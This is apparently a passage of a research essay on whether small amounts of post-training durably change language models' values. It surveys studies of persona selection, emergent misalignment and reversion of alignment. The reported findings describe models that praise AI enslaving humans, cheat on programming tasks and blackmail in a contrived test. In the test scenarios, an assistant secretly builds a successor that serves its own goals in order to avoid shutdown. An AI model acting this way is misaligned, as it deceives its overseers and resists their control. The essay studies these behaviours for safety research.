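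In some cases, though, post-training has effects beyond the chat format. It had mainly taught Claude Sonnet 4.5 how the assistant should reply, but another test by Marks and colleagues showed that it also changed what the model predicted a user would say. They wrote a message in which a user promised to set a harmless dice problem if a coin landed heads and to ask for a program to poison a city's water if it landed tails. They stopped the message before the result and had the model continue it. The model wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across many variants, it favoured the outcome that led to the better task, while its base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal chances.

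### Is there a character to overwrite?

Resocialization assumes a person who already has values. Aydin and colleagues doubt that a pretrained model has anything comparable, because nothing in ordinary pretraining encourages a single "I" to form. They describe the model as a "mixture of personas" drawn from everyone who contributed to the training text. This is a more serious problem for the analogy than any of the differences above, because post-training would have no existing character to overwrite.

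Marks and colleagues give the best-known version of this view, which they call the persona selection model and credit largely to earlier writers. They hold that a model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. Post-training then "elicits and refines" one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly talk to that character. A philosophical paper, *Where is the Mind?* (2026), describes post-training as shifting weight towards the assistant without eliminating the other personas.

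On this view, post-training is more like selecting a character the model can already produce than reforming the model. This applies the selection account within a single model. Barker's workshops may have selected their few lasting members without changing anyone's mind, and post-training might select a polite assistant in a similar way.

In a strict form of the view, each training example serves as evidence about who is speaking. For a character $h$ and an example $d$,

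$$P(h \mid d) \propto P(d \mid h)\,P(h).$$

Suppose a base model gives a 10 per cent chance to a careful assistant and 90 per cent to a careless one. It then trains on ten answers, each of which the careful assistant is twice as likely to give as the careless one. The odds go from 1:9 to 1,024:9, which is a 99 per cent chance of the careful assistant. The careless character is now unlikely but has not changed. Ten answers that the careless assistant is twice as likely to give would restore the original odds. The size of pretraining matters here only through the starting odds, so a small amount of post-training could have a large effect that an equally small amount could undo.

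There is good evidence that characters survive post-training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) prompted the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to continue stories about a character with some trait, such as being evil, and stories about a character with the opposite trait. They took the difference between the model's average internal activity in the two cases as a direction for the trait. Adding more of that direction while the model was writing made the trait stronger. Directions found after only 0.22 per cent of pretraining still had this effect on the model after all of its post-training.

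This is evidence that post-training did not completely rebuild the model's character. But the researchers had to push the model's activity in the evil direction to get evil answers. The experiment shows that the model could still produce such a character, and it doesn't measure how often the model would do so without that push.

The strict form is probably too strong, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge, and their coin test is one reason. Some internal features also appear only after post-training, although in one study they made up less than 1 per cent of the total. Fine-tuning can apparently teach small models to solve hard chess puzzles, an ability they lacked before. Marks and colleagues expect that their view may fit less well as post-training grows.

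Others object that reinforcement learning may not strengthen a single character. The essay *RL creates split personas* proposes that a model rewarded for cheating on complex programming tasks may learn to cheat only in similar tasks and still behave well elsewhere. The essay offers this as a framing, without new experiments. Another essay, *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, accepts the persona view for today's models but argues that enough reinforcement learning would take a model beyond any character in its data, by a process unlike human growth. A commenter replied that people who greatly increased their own intelligence would have no example to follow either.

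Even if a base model has no single character, it has existing tendencies that late training must overcome. When someone prompts it to act as an AI assistant, it draws on some mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour, which Tice and colleagues call the alignment prior. Researchers can measure this prior before post-training begins, and it can serve as the analogue of a recruit's earlier outlook. Tice and colleagues found that differences in the prior partly persisted after identical post-training. The question of whether a small amount of training can overwrite a character then becomes how far, and for how long, it can shift a set of probabilities.

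People are also less unified than the objection implies. A recruit may have been obedient at home and reckless with his friends, in keeping with Goffman's point about separate audiences. Basic training could work partly by making one of these sides the usual one. People and models may still differ greatly, since one body and one set of memories connect the recruit's various selves.

Developers could also arrange for a single character to form earlier. To test this, Minder and colleagues wrote a constitution and had a separate model add short first-person comments, based on the constitution's values, to about 10 per cent of the pretraining documents. The comments made up only about half a per cent of the tokens. One 3-billion-parameter model received them throughout pretraining, and another received the same comments only in the last stage. Both then had the same post-training.

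In moral dilemmas that the training hadn't covered, the model given early comments ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the model given late comments favoured learning and creativity, as did a model given none. Late comments were enough for a model to resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round its refusals. So the timing seems to have affected how the models ranked values but not whether they refused harmful requests. This somewhat supports the idea of raising a model, although the models were small and the researchers inferred their values from the probabilities they gave to multiple-choice answers.

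Minder and colleagues found that the early character became the assistant only when post-training connected the two, a step they call persona binding, and that the benefits shrank when the post-training examples didn't match the character. If that is right, a model can lose some of the benefit of good early training when its later training promotes a different character.

### What experiments on models could show

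Researchers can copy a model exactly, so they can test these ideas more cleanly on models than on soldiers. The simplest test is to change the setting after post-training without changing the parameters. If post-training replaced the old conduct, an unfamiliar format or language shouldn't bring it back. If it added an overlay, the old conduct should return, especially in settings that resemble pretraining documents. If the model has learned something like compliance, signs that someone is grading the answer should affect its conduct more than the format does. And if post-training selected a persona, a prompt that brings back one old trait should also bring back others that usually go with it.

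Another test is to retrain the old behaviour and count the examples needed. A model that has lost a behaviour should need as many as a similar model that never had it, and faster relearning would mean that something survived. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a related test for traces of fine-tuning after its reversal. The researchers fine-tuned a model on positive film reviews, then trained it in the other direction until its behaviour scored the same as at the start. The model still gave the reviews a higher probability than it had originally, by about 13 per cent per token after the longest training. Two models can therefore behave alike on a test but retain different traces of earlier training.

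Theories disagree about whether deeper training lasts longer. In their elasticity account, Ji and colleagues argue that models revert towards their earlier behaviour because pretraining uses far more data than alignment. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), this account predicts that more deeply aligned models revert faster, because they have moved further from their pretrained state.

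Brennan and colleagues predict the opposite for a learner that remembers everything. Suppose it has had $n_H$ lessons that rewarded good conduct, followed by $n$ lessons that rewarded only finishing the task. With no initial leaning either way, its chance of breaking the rule to finish the task is

$$f = \frac{1+n}{2+n_H+n}.$$

This reaches one half when $n = n_H$, so a habit that took 10,000 lessons to form takes another 10,000 to reverse. The first lapse comes much sooner, typically after about $\sqrt{2 n_H \ln 2}$ contrary lessons, which is about 12 when $n_H$ is 100 and 118 when it is 10,000. Because a hundred times as much good training delays the first lapse only tenfold, experimenters should record both the first lapse and the point at which the usual behaviour changes.

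The prediction depends heavily on memory. Brennan and colleagues also trained small neural networks to follow a rule and then rewarded them only for finishing the task. Networks that trained only on the newest example broke the rule more than 97 per cent of the time after 3.5 contrary lessons per situation, while one that kept training on its whole history broke it 12 per cent of the time after 21 such lessons. Ordinary fine-tuning repeats little or none of the earlier data, so it is usually closer to training on only the newest example.

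Brennan and colleagues propose training a language model in both orders, with lessons in good conduct either before or after training that rewards only the task. Their formula depends on the number of lessons of each kind, not their order. Bouton's experiments suggest that the first lesson should carry over better to a new setting, whichever lesson it is. If reversing the order changed the result in a new setting, with the amounts of training held equal, that would show that post-training is at a disadvantage because it comes late as well as because it is small.

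## Experiments on how much a small amount of post-training changes

In *LIMA*, the best-known study of small amounts of post-training, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how few examples can turn a base model into a usable assistant. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on exactly 1,000 examples, with no preference training or reinforcement learning. They took 750 of the examples from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote most of the others themselves. The set came to about 750,000 tokens, roughly one sixty-thousandth of the tokens in Olmo 3's post-training.

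People compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with other models on 300 test prompts. In 43 per cent of cases they judged its answers at least as good as those of OpenAI's GPT-4, and in 58 per cent at least as good as those of Google's Bard. They also tended to prefer it to a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. LIMA could hold a conversation although none of its 1,000 training examples contained one, and adding 30 sample dialogues to its training made it much better at this.

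Zhou and colleagues took these results as strong support for their superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that "a model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that the later stage teaches the model which of the formats it knows to use with users. By "alignment" they mostly meant becoming a helpful assistant. Only 13 of their thousand examples showed the model declining a harmful request, and LIMA learnt an assistant's manner much better than it learnt to handle such requests safely. On 30 sensitive test prompts it responded safely 80 per cent of the time, but it did so for only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

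### What the preference scores missed

People comparing two chat answers may reward a confident tone and a clear layout. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) showed that such preferences can be misleading. They fine-tuned one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on LIMA's examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7 per cent of the test problems and the mathematics copy 46.5 per cent. Yet GPT-4o, using LIMA's judging instructions to compare their answers to the same problems, rated the LIMA copy's answer better 84 per cent of the time and the mathematics copy's less than 1 per cent.

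They also sorted the models' mistakes by type. Errors of format had mostly gone after 100 examples, as the hypothesis would predict, but errors of reasoning kept falling as the training set grew into the thousands. Accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as

$$P \propto D^{1/b},$$

where $b$ is a constant for each model and task. Every doubling of the data therefore multiplied accuracy by the same factor. That can't continue for ever, since accuracy stops at 100 per cent, but there was no early plateau of the kind one would expect if post-training taught only style.

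Defenders of the hypothesis could reply that the ability was already there and just took a lot of data to bring out. This reply is impossible to refute because "ability" and "bring out" have no agreed meaning.

### The shortest program that does the job

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* offers a definition that researchers can measure. Take a task $T$, such as school mathematics, and a target score $\delta$, such as 90 per cent. The task's complexity, given a model with parameters $\theta$, is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target when it can use the model:

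$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\operatorname{len}(P) : \operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

Without a model, the program would have to contain everything needed to read a question in English and work out the answer, but with a good model it might need only a few worked examples to put in the prompt. Under the hypothesis, many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one when a pretrained model is available.

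Nobody can compute the true minimum, but any program that works sets an upper limit on it. The researchers built three kinds of programs, which contained either a compressed prompt, compressed training examples that the program used to fine-tune the model, or a small set of extra parameters. They measured each program's length in bits, including its data but not the standard software libraries, and recorded the best score at each length.

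Very short programs greatly improved the models' scores. The pretrained models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent of the mathematics problems without help, but a program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2 per cent. The same model needed a program of about 150 kilobytes to reach 78.4 per cent, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. This is consistent with Raghavendra and colleagues' result, because most of the score can require little information while the rest requires far more.

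The researchers typically needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes to get the best score they could from the pretrained models. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 required about 0.6 megabytes for mathematics and 3 megabytes for following instructions. SmolLM3, a smaller open model, required about 6 gigabytes for mathematics. After post-training, programs of less than a kilobyte were enough for strong performance, and programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes improved it little.

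This collapse is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it looks. A post-trained model may need a shorter program because post-training put the missing information into its parameters, and post-training for both models included training questions from the two tests. The 545-byte program is better evidence because it worked on a model that hadn't been post-trained.

These results concern abilities and instruction following, not values. If a base model can write both a kind reply and a cruel one, a single sentence of instruction is enough to get either. We can't infer from the length of that instruction which reply the model will give when nobody specifies.

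### Which stage sets a model's opinions

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' values directly during post-training. They started from four base models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. They fine-tuned each on either WildChat, a public dataset of real conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, or Alpaca, a public synthetic set of instructions and answers. At intervals they asked the model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and collected five answers to each. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92 per cent.

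Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers quickly. When the smallest Llama model was trained on WildChat, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, and came close to its peak within the first 9 per cent of training. Training on Alpaca hardly changed the probability of a neutral answer but raised that of a supportive one by 15 points. The models learned the slant of their training examples. Of the examples on relevant topics, 72 per cent in WildChat were neutral and 67 per cent in Alpaca were supportive, though both datasets are mainly meant to teach a model to follow instructions.

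Bhatia and colleagues then applied three kinds of preference training, including DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model, using two popular datasets. They concluded that this rarely changes the values set by fine-tuning, which is a fair summary, but there were exceptions. On climate change, reinforcement learning raised support by 20 points, and a variant of DPO called SimPO raised it by 27. Both effects were larger than Alpaca's effect on immigration.

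The usual stability seems to come largely from the data. In both preference datasets, the preferred and rejected answers differed mainly in length, tone and style, so they provided little signal for changing the model's opinions. Bhatia and colleagues tested this by writing pairs of answers that took opposite sides. DPO raised support on immigration by 53 points when they marked the supportive answers as better, but moved the model only part of the way toward opposition when they marked the opposing answers as better. Reinforcement learning still had almost no effect, probably because of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Its effect grew when they weakened that penalty.

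The study is also limited to stances the model takes in a chat. Like a single questionnaire in Kelman's experiment, it can't show whether the model would act on the same view in a different setting.

Researchers at Google DeepMind found a similar pattern in much larger models. They gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning, then compared them with the released versions. The fine-tuned and released versions were very alike in how they handled harmful requests, how often they cheated on a programming task and how often they seemed aware of being tested. The researchers had not expected this and warned that it might not hold for other model families or later versions of Gemini.

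In a follow-up, Google DeepMind reported that removing bad examples from the fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly as a way to remove bad conduct. Traits that persisted included negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. Evidence that a training stage affects conduct therefore doesn't establish which examples in that stage are responsible.

### Trying to predict the change

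*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* reports a different pattern in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. It ranks 265 values by how often the model favoured them in nearly 44,000 requests, each of which implicitly asked it to choose between two values. Supervised fine-tuning moved safety-related values up the ranking. DPO then moved them down again, and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards changed little, so the finished model did not give safety much priority.

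This is in tension with *Value Drifts*, where preference training changed values little. The two studies measured different things, but a more interesting explanation is that Olmo's preference data may have contained a real contrast in values, perhaps between complying and refusing. Bhatia and colleagues showed with artificial preference pairs that DPO can shift values when the data contains such a contrast.

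The researchers then tried to predict such changes using only the dataset and the model before this training. For supervised fine-tuning, they compared the model's internal activity on each example answer with its activity on its own answer. For DPO, they compared its activity on the preferred and rejected answers. They averaged these differences over the dataset and measured how closely the average aligned with a direction representing each value. The predictions generally correlated with the real changes, and a sample of 1 per cent of the data gave similar predictions.

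They called the results "somewhat inconclusive", for good reason. Many of the values rise and fall with the model's general readiness to refuse, so a method that detects only changes in refusal can appear to predict dozens of separate values. The method also failed on a dataset meant to teach harmlessness. It predicted a safer model because the preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones. But even the preferred answers were less safe than Olmo's own would have been, and training on them made Olmo less safe.

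In this work, the researchers ran DPO on 16,000 pairs, then repeated it from the same starting model with the labels swapped, so that every rejected answer became the preferred one. The swapped version, which pushed towards refusal, changed the model's values more. They inferred that it was easier to make this model safer than to undo the safety it had already learned. Bhatia and colleagues also found that DPO caused a larger shift when the data agreed with the model's existing leaning. These are only two results, but they count against the idea that the latest data alone determine a model's values.

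### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

Emergent misalignment is a dramatic example of a small dataset having broad effects. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first released the finding in February 2025 and published it as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, as intended, and did so for more than 80 per cent of new requests.

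It also changed in ways unrelated to programming. It sometimes answered harmless questions by saying that AI should enslave humans, praising Nazi ideology or recommending something dangerous. On eight selected questions, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. For the more capable GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50 per cent. These rates depend heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the rate was 6 per cent on a wider set of 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance.

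Control models trained on secure code did not become misaligned in this way. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. The insecure code was therefore not enough by itself to cause the misalignment. Betley and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the apparent intent behind the answers, which is malicious when the assistant slips a flaw into a stranger's program but helpful when a teacher has requested one.

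Other researchers have since produced the effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, and the effect appeared at rates of up to 40 per cent. Betley and colleagues also found it in a base model, so it doesn't depend on earlier post-training.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI offer the leading explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They compared models' internal activity before and after such fine-tuning and found several features they called "misaligned personas", including a toxic one that controlled the effect most strongly. On this account, training on insecure code makes the model more likely to play a malicious character, and therefore to express that character's other opinions. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless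 examples was enough to restore the model's alignment.

A small amount of training on good conduct can also improve a model's behaviour more widely. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5 per cent of a model's ordinary reinforcement-learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and caution. The model scored higher on 44 of 53 independent tests of alignment and beneficial behaviour than a model that had the same amount of training without those conversations, and its average score across all 53 was 9 points higher. Thirty of the improvements and three declines were statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. When the 5 per cent consisted only of conversations about health, the model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception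 and of cheating at programming.

### Selecting or rewriting

A small dataset might have such broad effects because it selects a way of behaving that the model had already learned, as in the persona selection model. Or a model's values might just be easy to rewrite because nothing in pretraining made them stable. The effects of brief training might not last in either case, but for different reasons. If post-training selects a behavior, the other behaviors the model had learned are still available and could return. If it rewrites the model's values, the old behavior is gone, but the next dataset can replace the new behavior just as easily.

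Nadaf's experiments are some of the most direct evidence for selection. He took a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had not been fine-tuned on bad advice and gave it the same answers twice, once after a description of a reckless speaker and once after a description of a careful one. By comparing the model's internal activity in the two cases, he found a small set of directions that represent the kind of person speaking, and these were similar across four unrelated subjects. When he blocked those directions during fine-tuning on bad data, misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, whereas blocking random directions had no effect. When he amplified them in the model without this fine-tuning, up to 45.4 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

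This suggests that the model already had what the broad change relied on before it was trained on the bad data. But the blocking also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, which could by itself explain why the broad change didn't appear. Nadaf also used a single model that had already been through post-training, so the directions could have come from that post-training rather than from pretraining.

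Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, also got strong effects by amplifying individual features, which raised misalignment rates in aligned models to as much as 62 per cent. Fine-tuning on related human-written documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers based on the same content did. Training on text about a villain is apparently not enough, and the model may have to be trained to give the villain's answers as its own.

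The speed of recovery also seems to favour selection. If 6,000 examples had destroyed the model's earlier values, it would be odd for a few hundred to restore them. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that very fast recovery can be an artefact. In its experiments, a handful of good examples seemed to realign the model almost at once, largely because the answers differed in length. When the lengths were made similar, the researchers could still switch models between misalignment and alignment repeatedly. Easy switching in both directions is what one would expect if training selects between two surviving characters, but also if values are easy to rewrite.

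Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that the model switches character. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how close each of 822 test prompts was to the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, closer prompts tended to get more malicious answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. They found no such pattern when they simply instructed a model to be evil. They also found that fine-tuning examples written as programming tasks produced about half as much misalignment as examples with the same content written as advice.

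This is good evidence against a complete change of character, which should affect near and distant prompts alike. It doesn't show that pretraining is irrelevant, because the distances come from the model as it was before the bad data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that internal activity measured beforehand could predict how aligned the answers would be afterwards. What was already in the model, whether or not it takes the form of a character, seems to shape where a new lesson spreads.

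Changing the pretraining data is a more direct test. Tice and colleagues' four models were pretrained on different amounts of text about good and bad AI. All four became misaligned when fine-tuned on three sets of harmful advice. This seems to be evidence against selection, since a model trained on less text about malicious AI should be less likely to imitate it.

But selection predicts a difference in how much bad data is needed, which may be invisible at the end of training. Suppose each bad example makes the malicious character 1 per cent more likely relative to the good one. If the odds against the malicious character start at $K$ to 1, the number of examples needed to make the two equally likely is

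$$n = \frac{\ln K}{\ln 1.01}.$$

For odds of 9 to 1 this is about 220 examples, and for a million to one it is about 1,400. After 6,000 examples both models would be thoroughly misaligned, even though one started out over a hundred thousand times less inclined to be. The 1 per cent figure is made up, but because the number of examples grows only with the logarithm of the odds, even an enormous difference in pretraining could make little difference after heavy fine-tuning.

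Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) used an artificial language in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* so that they could control the pretraining completely. Each task had two acceptable answers, one of which they arbitrarily labelled misaligned. They pretrained a small model on both, trained it to give the aligned answer everywhere, and then trained it to give the misaligned answer in one subject area. On the easiest task, the model then gave misaligned answers 15 to 18 per cent of the time in other areas, whether such answers had made up a third of the pretraining data or all of it. On the hardest task, this rate rose from about 7 per cent when a third of the pretraining data was misaligned to 15 per cent when all of it was.

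Earlier exposure therefore mattered where the model had learned the task poorly. The language contained no malicious characters, so a model can generalize what it is taught without drawing on one. Even at the low end of that range, the misaligned answer was common in pretraining, so these figures don't show what happens when it is almost absent.

A cleaner test would reverse which traits go together in pretraining. Researchers could pretrain one small model on stories in which careless programmers are cruel, and another on stories in which they are kind, with the same amount of cruelty and kindness in each set. They would then fine-tune both models on careless code alone and check their conduct after every few dozen examples. If fine-tuning selects from combinations of traits learned in pretraining, the first model should become crueller and the second kinder. If it rewrites values instead,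 both should change in the same way. A third model, pretrained without cruel characters, would show whether fine-tuning can still produce cruelty, and how many more examples that takes.

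## Experiments on which pretrained tendencies survive post-training

Pretraining a model costs far more than fine-tuning one, so researchers have rarely changed it in order to study values. Tice and colleagues did so with four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each of which took about 20,000 processor-hours. All four had the same design and the same post-training, but their earlier training text differed in what it contained about AI:

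- The baseline model had ordinary web text, with whatever people happen to write about AI.
- For the filtered model, the researchers removed most documents about AI and filled the gap with repeats of other text.
- A third model had the ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AI systems behaving badly, which made up about 1 per cent of the tokens.
- The fourth had the ordinary text plus the same amount of synthetic text about AI systems behaving well.

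The synthetic documents were written as research papers, news reports, lecture transcripts, science fiction and film plots. They also included explanations of why the AI had turned down the alternative.

To test the models, the researchers described a situation and offered an AI assistant two actions. In one scenario, the assistant has to design its own successor. It can make the successor follow the developers' goals, or make it appear to follow them while secretly serving the assistant's own goals. The bad option always has some practical appeal, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The table gives the share of bad choices before any post-training.

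| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (baseline) | 45% | 40% |
| AI documents removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad-AI documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Good-AI documents added | 9% | 6% |

For each scenario in the first column, the researchers had generated about 2,800 good-AI documents and as many bad-AI documents about similar situations, which looks a lot like teaching to the test. The second column checks for this with 1,503 scenarios for which they generated no documents. There, the good-AI documents helped just as much, but the harm from the bad-AI documents disappeared. However, the same language model wrote both sets of questions, in the same two-option format and on similar themes. The second column therefore shows that the effect carries over to new scenarios, but not to a long task with real tools, which models this small can't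 manage.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. With a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) to be helpful, honest and harmless, the baseline chose badly 34 per cent of the time and the model with good-AI documents did so 9 per cent of the time.

The gap between these two models had shrunk from 36 points to 25 because the baseline caught up a little, from 45 to 34 per cent, while the other model stayed at 9. Some of that catching up was due to the system prompt. In a study of people, the smaller gap would count as partial fade-out, even though only the baseline had changed. The pretraining difference persisted through post-training, much as former believers keep some of the outlook of a religion they have left.

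### Timing, amount or content

The safety examples used in post-training mostly concerned toxic content and requests for dangerous information, whereas the test scenarios concerned deception and the pursuit of power. The baseline's 34 per cent is therefore a poor guide to what post-training could achieve if developers directed it at these scenarios. Tice and colleagues think the mismatch may also explain why the good-AI model became slightly worse after post-training in some settings.

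It is harder to explain why the model trained with bad-AI documents, which started out worse than the baseline, chose badly less often after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clearer representation of bad conduct may be easier to train out of it. The good-AI documents also described the bad option before rejecting it, so both models were trained on far more material about such dilemmas than the filtered model, which had almost none. But there was only one training run of each kind, so some of the difference between models could be due to chance.

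The researchers also varied when they added the documents. Some models received them only in midtraining, the last 9 per cent of base training, and others only in an extra billion tokens after that. These late versions received about 500 million tokens of synthetic text, compared with 5.5 billion for the models that received it throughout. After post-training, the model with good-AI documents throughout chose badly 13.2 per cent of the time, and the one that received them only in the extra training did so 15.2 per cent of the time, a difference of two points for eleven times as much text. Adding documents throughout also lowered general ability slightly more. The average score on seven tests fell from 49 to 45 per cent, compared with 47 for the late versions.

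The amount of text seems to have mattered little within this range. Content mattered a great deal, since equal amounts of text about good and bad AI produced rates of 9 and 51 per cent before post-training. Timing mattered at least for the bad-AI documents, because adding them late left a model worse than the baseline after post-training.

The study doesn't show whether early documents have a lasting effect of their own, because no model received them only early. The models that received documents throughout also received them in midtraining. One could test this by adding 500 million tokens of good-AI documents to the first tenth of pretraining and none afterwards. If the benefit vanished by the end, the late documents produced nearly all of the benefit in the study. Late text also had an advantage unrelated to its position, because midtraining began with a raised learning rate.

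*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports a different best time to introduce safety data. The study started adding the data at different points in pretraining, then fine-tuned the models on harmless mathematics. Under ordinary sampling, models whose safety data began after about 20 per cent of pretraining stayed safest. Before fine-tuning, the least safe model was one trained only on safe text. This agrees with Tice and colleagues' finding that removing bad examples has less effect than adding good ones.

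### Elasticity

If pretraining leaves tendencies that post-training doesn't remove, further training might bring them back. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this tendency to revert "elasticity" and derives it from the theory of data compression.

A language model can be used to compress text. If it gives the next token a probability $p$, an ideal code needs $-\log_2 p$ bits to encode that token, so a token with probability one half takes one bit and a token with probability one eighth takes three. Training a model to predict text better is therefore the same as training it to compress text into fewer bits.

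Now suppose one model has to compress an enormous pile of web text and a small pile of alignment examples, and its capacity is limited. Saving a hundredth of a bit per token on the web text may be worth more in total than saving a whole bit per token on the alignment examples. If someone adds a little new data that fits neither pile, the cheapest way to make room for it is to predict the small pile worse. Ji and colleagues' result is that the damage to each dataset is inversely proportional to its size, which they compare to a row of springs:

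$$F \propto |\mathcal{D}_i| \cdot \Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal{P}_\theta \,\|\, \mathcal{P}_{\mathcal{D}_i}\big).$$

Here $|\mathcal{D}_i|$ is the size of dataset $i$, and $\Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is how much further the new data moves the model's predictions from that dataset. The "force" $F$ is the same for every dataset, just as a pull on springs joined end to end acts equally on each and stretches the weakest most. If the pretraining set is 1,000 times larger than the alignment set, new data that moves the model 0.5 units away from the alignment examples moves it only 0.0005 units away from the pretraining text.

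The theorem's weak point is that it describes a model trained on all the datasets together and ignores the order in which real training uses them. If alignment examples made up less than 1 per cent of a single pool, they would hardly affect the model, except in contexts that only they contain, such as the chat format. Yet post-training changes models a great deal, presumably in part because it comes last. Tice and colleagues' late versions raise the same difficulty, since 500 million tokens at the end did nearly as much as 5.5 billion spread throughout. Ji and colleagues note a different limitation. Their proof assumes a particular distribution of probability across possible answers, which nobody has verified.

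In their first experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned a base model in three equal stages and saved a copy after each. They then trained earlier copies on answers written by later ones, and later copies on answers written by earlier ones. Training later copies on earlier copies' answers gave a lower training error in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. The margin ranged from substantial (0.227 against 0.323) to almost nothing (0.1719 against 0.1721). Ji and colleagues conclude that models resist alignment, but the earlier copies' answers may have been easier to predict, or the later copies may have become better at fitting answers of any kind.

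The second experiment tested reversion more directly. The researchers trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews, then on between 100 and 2,000 negative ones, and did the same with safe and unsafe answers to questions. Models with more positive training scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster once the negative training began and ended up lower. Scores then levelled off, after an initial fall that was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

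A model that starts higher has further to fall, which could explain why it fell faster but not why it ended up lower. The lower endpoint needs another explanation, but this need not be a pull towards pretraining. Training on negative reviews makes a model more negative even without such a pull, and a model that has practised telling positive from negative may be easier to shift in either direction. Training the models on something unrelated and checking whether the old behaviour returns would be more informative. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, which builds on the theory, predicts that reversion depends on the training examples, and that those most at odds with the aligned model's predictions cause the most reversion.

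The spring image is also slightly misleading, because a spring returns when released, whereas in these experiments the return came from more training.

### Compassion for animals

Concern for animals is a convenient value for such a test, because ordinary post-training seldom tries to strengthen or weaken it. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that had already been post-trained. They trained one copy on about 2,500 synthetic documents and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. The documents resembled institutional reports and presented concern for animal welfare as something that competent organizations and well-trained AI systems have, without instructions to care about animals.

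The researchers then trained both copies on ordinary instructions and answers unrelated to animals. Another language model graded the copies' answers to 26 questions, for instance on whether they considered an animal's interests when the user hadn't mentioned them.

| Ordinary examples since the animal training | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
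| None | 76.8% | 40.4% | 36.4 points |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% | 6.2 points |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% | 0.5 points |

The two steps of the apparent fade-out in the last column have different causes. Over the first 2,500 examples, the document-trained model lost 29 points. Over the next 2,500, it gained a little, and the other model caught up with it. A human follow-up that reported only the gap between two groups would not show this difference.

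The size of the initial lead is weak evidence about whether documents teach values better than conversations do, because the first model learned from 5.12 million relevant tokens and the second from 0.19 million. The 29-point loss doesn't depend on that comparison. Brazilek and Tidmarsh point out that this loss seems to conflict with Tice and colleagues' result. They suspect that the order of training matters, since they added their documents after a model had become an assistant and Tice and colleagues added theirs before. They also used 5 million tokens, while Tice and colleagues used 500 million or more.

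Some of the effect may have survived. In a separate experiment, Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared a model trained on documents about animals with one trained on documents about urban density. The first model showed more compassion towards people, even though its documents never mentioned them, and it still did after ordinary fine-tuning. However, that test had only 15 questions.

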